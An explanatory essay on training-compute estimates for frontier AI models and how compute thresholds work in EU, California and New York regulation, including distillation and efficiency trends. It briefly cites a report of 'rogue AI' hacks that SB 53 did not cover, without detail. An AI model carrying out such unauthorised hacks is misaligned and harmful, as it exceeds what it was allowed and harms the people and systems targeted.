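Outsiders rarely find out whether their compute estimates for closed models were right. On December 4, two of Anthropic's co-founders, Sam McCandlish and Kaplan, partly answered this question by saying that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP and that outside estimates had been too high. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of the models below this level set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage saying that in many cases the models had used "considerably less", and links to McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training. Anthropic's figure was therefore lower than outsiders expected even though it may count more compute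 than Epoch's main column does.

The statement is hard to use as a precise test, though, because Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how it counted compute. If it built several releases on one pretrained model, it could have counted the shared pretraining for each of them, as Epoch would, or only for the first. It may or may not have included the compute other models used to produce training data. "Most" also allows exceptions among the largest models, which are the ones regulators care about.

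Nor does it directly contradict the Claude figures in Epoch AI's list, which covers none of the 2026 models:

| Model | Epoch's estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Comments on cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

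Only Opus 4, from 2025, has an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch marked that estimate speculative and thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If stronger models a year later mostly needed less than 10^26, the lower half of that range now looks more likely. The statement also casts some doubt on Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. One leading laboratory seems to be contributing fewer such models than its position would suggest, though this does not refute the projection, which covers all developers.

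The most instructive response came from Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size and cost of frontier models. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov worked out which assumptions would have to change if the real figure was about a quarter of that:

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
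|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60 to 70% | About 40% |

In the operation count, the number of tokens is the number of parameters times a ratio, so training compute is 6 × ratio × parameters². The earlier guess gives 6 × 120 × (650 billion)², or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the revised one gives 7.3 × 10^25. Making the model about 30% smaller halves the compute because the parameter count is squared, and halving the ratio halves it again. The hardware estimate is consistent with this, since half as many chips, each running at half the peak speed because of the 16-bit format, do a quarter of the work in the same time.

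Utilization affects the estimate less directly. Nesov inferred the model's size from Anthropic's price and probable profit margin. If the chips that serve users run less efficiently than Nesov assumed, each parameter costs more to run, and a smaller model can explain the same price. Underestimating serving costs therefore led Nesov to overestimate the model's size and, with it, the training compute.

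Nesov's revision is a guess that fits the new limit, and other guesses would fit equally well. For instance, keeping the model at 650 billion active parameters and cutting the ratio to 30 tokens per parameter gives 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov also thinks Anthropic's largest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP possible for Fable 5.0.

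## What the number can do for regulation

Under a compute threshold, a developer adds up a model's training compute and takes on extra duties if the total exceeds a number set in law. In California's AI safety law, that number is 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's two guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, 3.0 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, fall on opposite sides of it, so the law would class these as frontier models only if the first guess is right.

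### The case for a threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for picking out general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and therefore, more loosely, with risk. A developer knows the planned amount before anyone can test the model, as Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu had also argued. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A threshold also leaves most researchers alone, since a model trained with 10^22 FLOP is a thousand times below even the European threshold.

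Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they want to use the threshold only as a first filter. Developers would evaluate models above it and notify the authorities about them, and the required safety measures would depend on the results. Under this design, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have to do some tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it would go unexamined, which is a reason to set the threshold low. There would be more reason to set it high if a law imposed heavy duties based on compute alone.

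### Who sees the figure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training compute and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so officials can obtain figures that may not be public. Open-source developers are exempt from this documentation duty unless their model poses systemic risk.

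California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that a developer is covered as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed that amount. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, while smaller developers above the compute threshold need only publish a high-level report. These reports include details such as a model's release date and intended uses. The law does not require developers to publish the compute total.

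New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and, after amendments, closely follows California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, notes that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and about the computing power of their largest clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

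| Rule | Threshold | Role of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Triggers notification; officials can obtain it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Decides who is covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Decides who is covered |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Triggered reports to the Commerce Department |

None of these rules makes developers publish their training compute, so none gives researchers the figures Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu asked for. The public also can't check a developer's claim that a model is below the threshold, because Epoch's estimates for closed models are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

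### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A fixed legal threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had counted 33 such models by mid-2025, so the forecast implies three to nine times as many within three and a half years. The paper also forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

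Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That is a manageable number, but the rule would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which leading laboratories keep secret. If regulators believed the record was 10^27 FLOP when it was really 3 × 10^26, they would mistakenly exempt every model between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26.

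### What to count

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how they treated the rest. *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes what has changed since then. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the compute, and an operation used for it can add far more capability than one used for pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning with a fifth of the compute used for pretraining raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A law that adds the two stages together counts every operation equally. Nobody knows how to weight them, because the gain also depends on how good the pretrained model was.

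Developers also spend compute outside both stages. They train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and they use existing models to write training text, called synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Biden's order did not. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data.

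Distillation is harder to classify. A small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher", and can be much more capable than you would expect from its own training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

Suppose a student model with 50 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its teacher model has 200 billion parameters and makes a prediction for each of those tokens. Each prediction takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so the predictions add 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's own training, on 30 trillion tokens, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

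| Compute included | Student's total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All of the above and teacher's training | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The totals differ by a factor of eight. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, say the method of measurement usually changes the result by no more than a factor of two, so in this example the choice of what to include matters more.

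Each way of counting a teacher model's compute toward its students is open to reasonable objections. If the law ignores the teacher, a developer can put most of its compute into a large model that it never releases and sell lightly regulated students. The EU and California would still cover the developer if the teacher exceeded their thresholds and fell within their rules, but a student made by another company might not be covered. If the law counts the teacher's full training compute toward each student, the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is counted ten times for ten students, and even a tiny student exceeds the European threshold. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would reward a developer for releasing more of them.

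As another solution, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. This avoids adding the teacher's compute to the distilled model's, but someone still has to know that the teacher was a frontier model. The developer of phi-4 used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce training data, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's training compute. A developer that relies on another company's closed model may be unable to calculate its own total. This is a practical reason for reporting that the original six did not include.

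### Does compute still track capability?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep outperforming older, larger ones. Hooker notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many parameters.

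The example is weaker evidence against compute than against parameter counts. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so the totals are about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The better model used about a fifth of the compute, a large saving but much smaller than the factor of 20 in parameters. Hooker's broader point still stands, because a fivefold saving within a year can move a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

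In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens. They placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, and found that algorithmic efficiency improves by an estimated factor of about six a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

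Kaplan argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below that figure, which makes this more than a theoretical possibility. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because a laboratory also needs compute to test new methods, and a threshold for a single model does not count most of those experiments.

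Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, has to fall as methods improve. One meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining compute grows by a factor of four to five a year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, two years of these trends would put the first threshold near 3 × 10^24 and the second near 2 × 10^27. Much of the disagreement about the right number arises because people want thresholds for different purposes.

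The same trend weakens proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN points out that one such plan would let algorithmic progress become public, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run of 10^25 needs about 2,900, which a government would find much harder to notice.

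### Lower thresholds and other tests

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, McCandlish said that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers' models, and that it had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

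McCandlish also said that the rules had missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. A lower threshold might not be enough to cover such cases, because SB 53 also defines narrowly which incidents developers must report. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

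David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the 10^25 FLOP threshold. When Anthropic's draft of a federal bill circulated in October, he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His worry has some basis, since a training run of that size may cost roughly $30 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most such companies from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a capable laboratory with little revenue.

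Sacks's other argument depends on the compute of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 Sacks put this compute at roughly 10^27 FLOP, or 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, are within a factor of ten of the threshold. The threshold is therefore much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. OpenAI's or Google's models may still be near 10^27 FLOP, but neither side in the debate can show that they are.

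SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, including its compute threshold, and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first criterion but badly on the last as long as developers keep their figures secret. The obvious remedy would be to require developers to report their training compute to the state.

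A separate state report, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state set baseline standards for the models covered and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing could eventually replace compute as the main measure of danger. But to test models during training, testers have to know which runs to examine before there is much to test, and Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to identify those runs.

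Some legislators prefer to regulate by the size of the developer. A bill in Michigan does not use compute and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier to audit than the number of operations used in training, but a spending threshold could cover a rich company with a modest model and miss a small, efficient company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, advised against thresholds based on the developer's properties for this reason. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's summary, such thresholds could miss important companies, and training compute might be the most attractive option.

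Regulators could also look at a company's compute as a whole. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, improving capabilities and other work, and that an independent auditor check the figures. This would avoid disputes over which model's total should include the compute used for a teacher model or a batch of synthetic data, since the company's account would include all of it. The disclosures would give little information about how dangerous any one model is, so they would work better alongside a threshold for individual models than in place of one.

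### Whether reporting becomes less useful

If compute predicts capability less well, a regulator can learn less about a model from a single figure. A developer that reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP might have an ordinary model or one of the best in the world. Reporting has become somewhat less useful as a warning about individual models, and will become even less useful if efficiency keeps improving at roughly the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

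Reporting has become more valuable for measuring that rate. Suppose a laboratory reaches a certain test score with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and matches it a year later with 1.5 × 10^25, so its methods have become six times as efficient. If outsiders have to estimate both figures, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true improvement could be anything from 54-fold to none. Regulators would urgently need to change any fixed threshold if the improvement were 54-fold, but not if there were no improvement.

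Final compute totals would not be enough for regulators on their own. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Measured progress therefore depends on the scale of the training runs, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to account for this. To be useful to regulators now, a report would have to include results from smaller runs and separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is considerably more than the single number that Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu requested.
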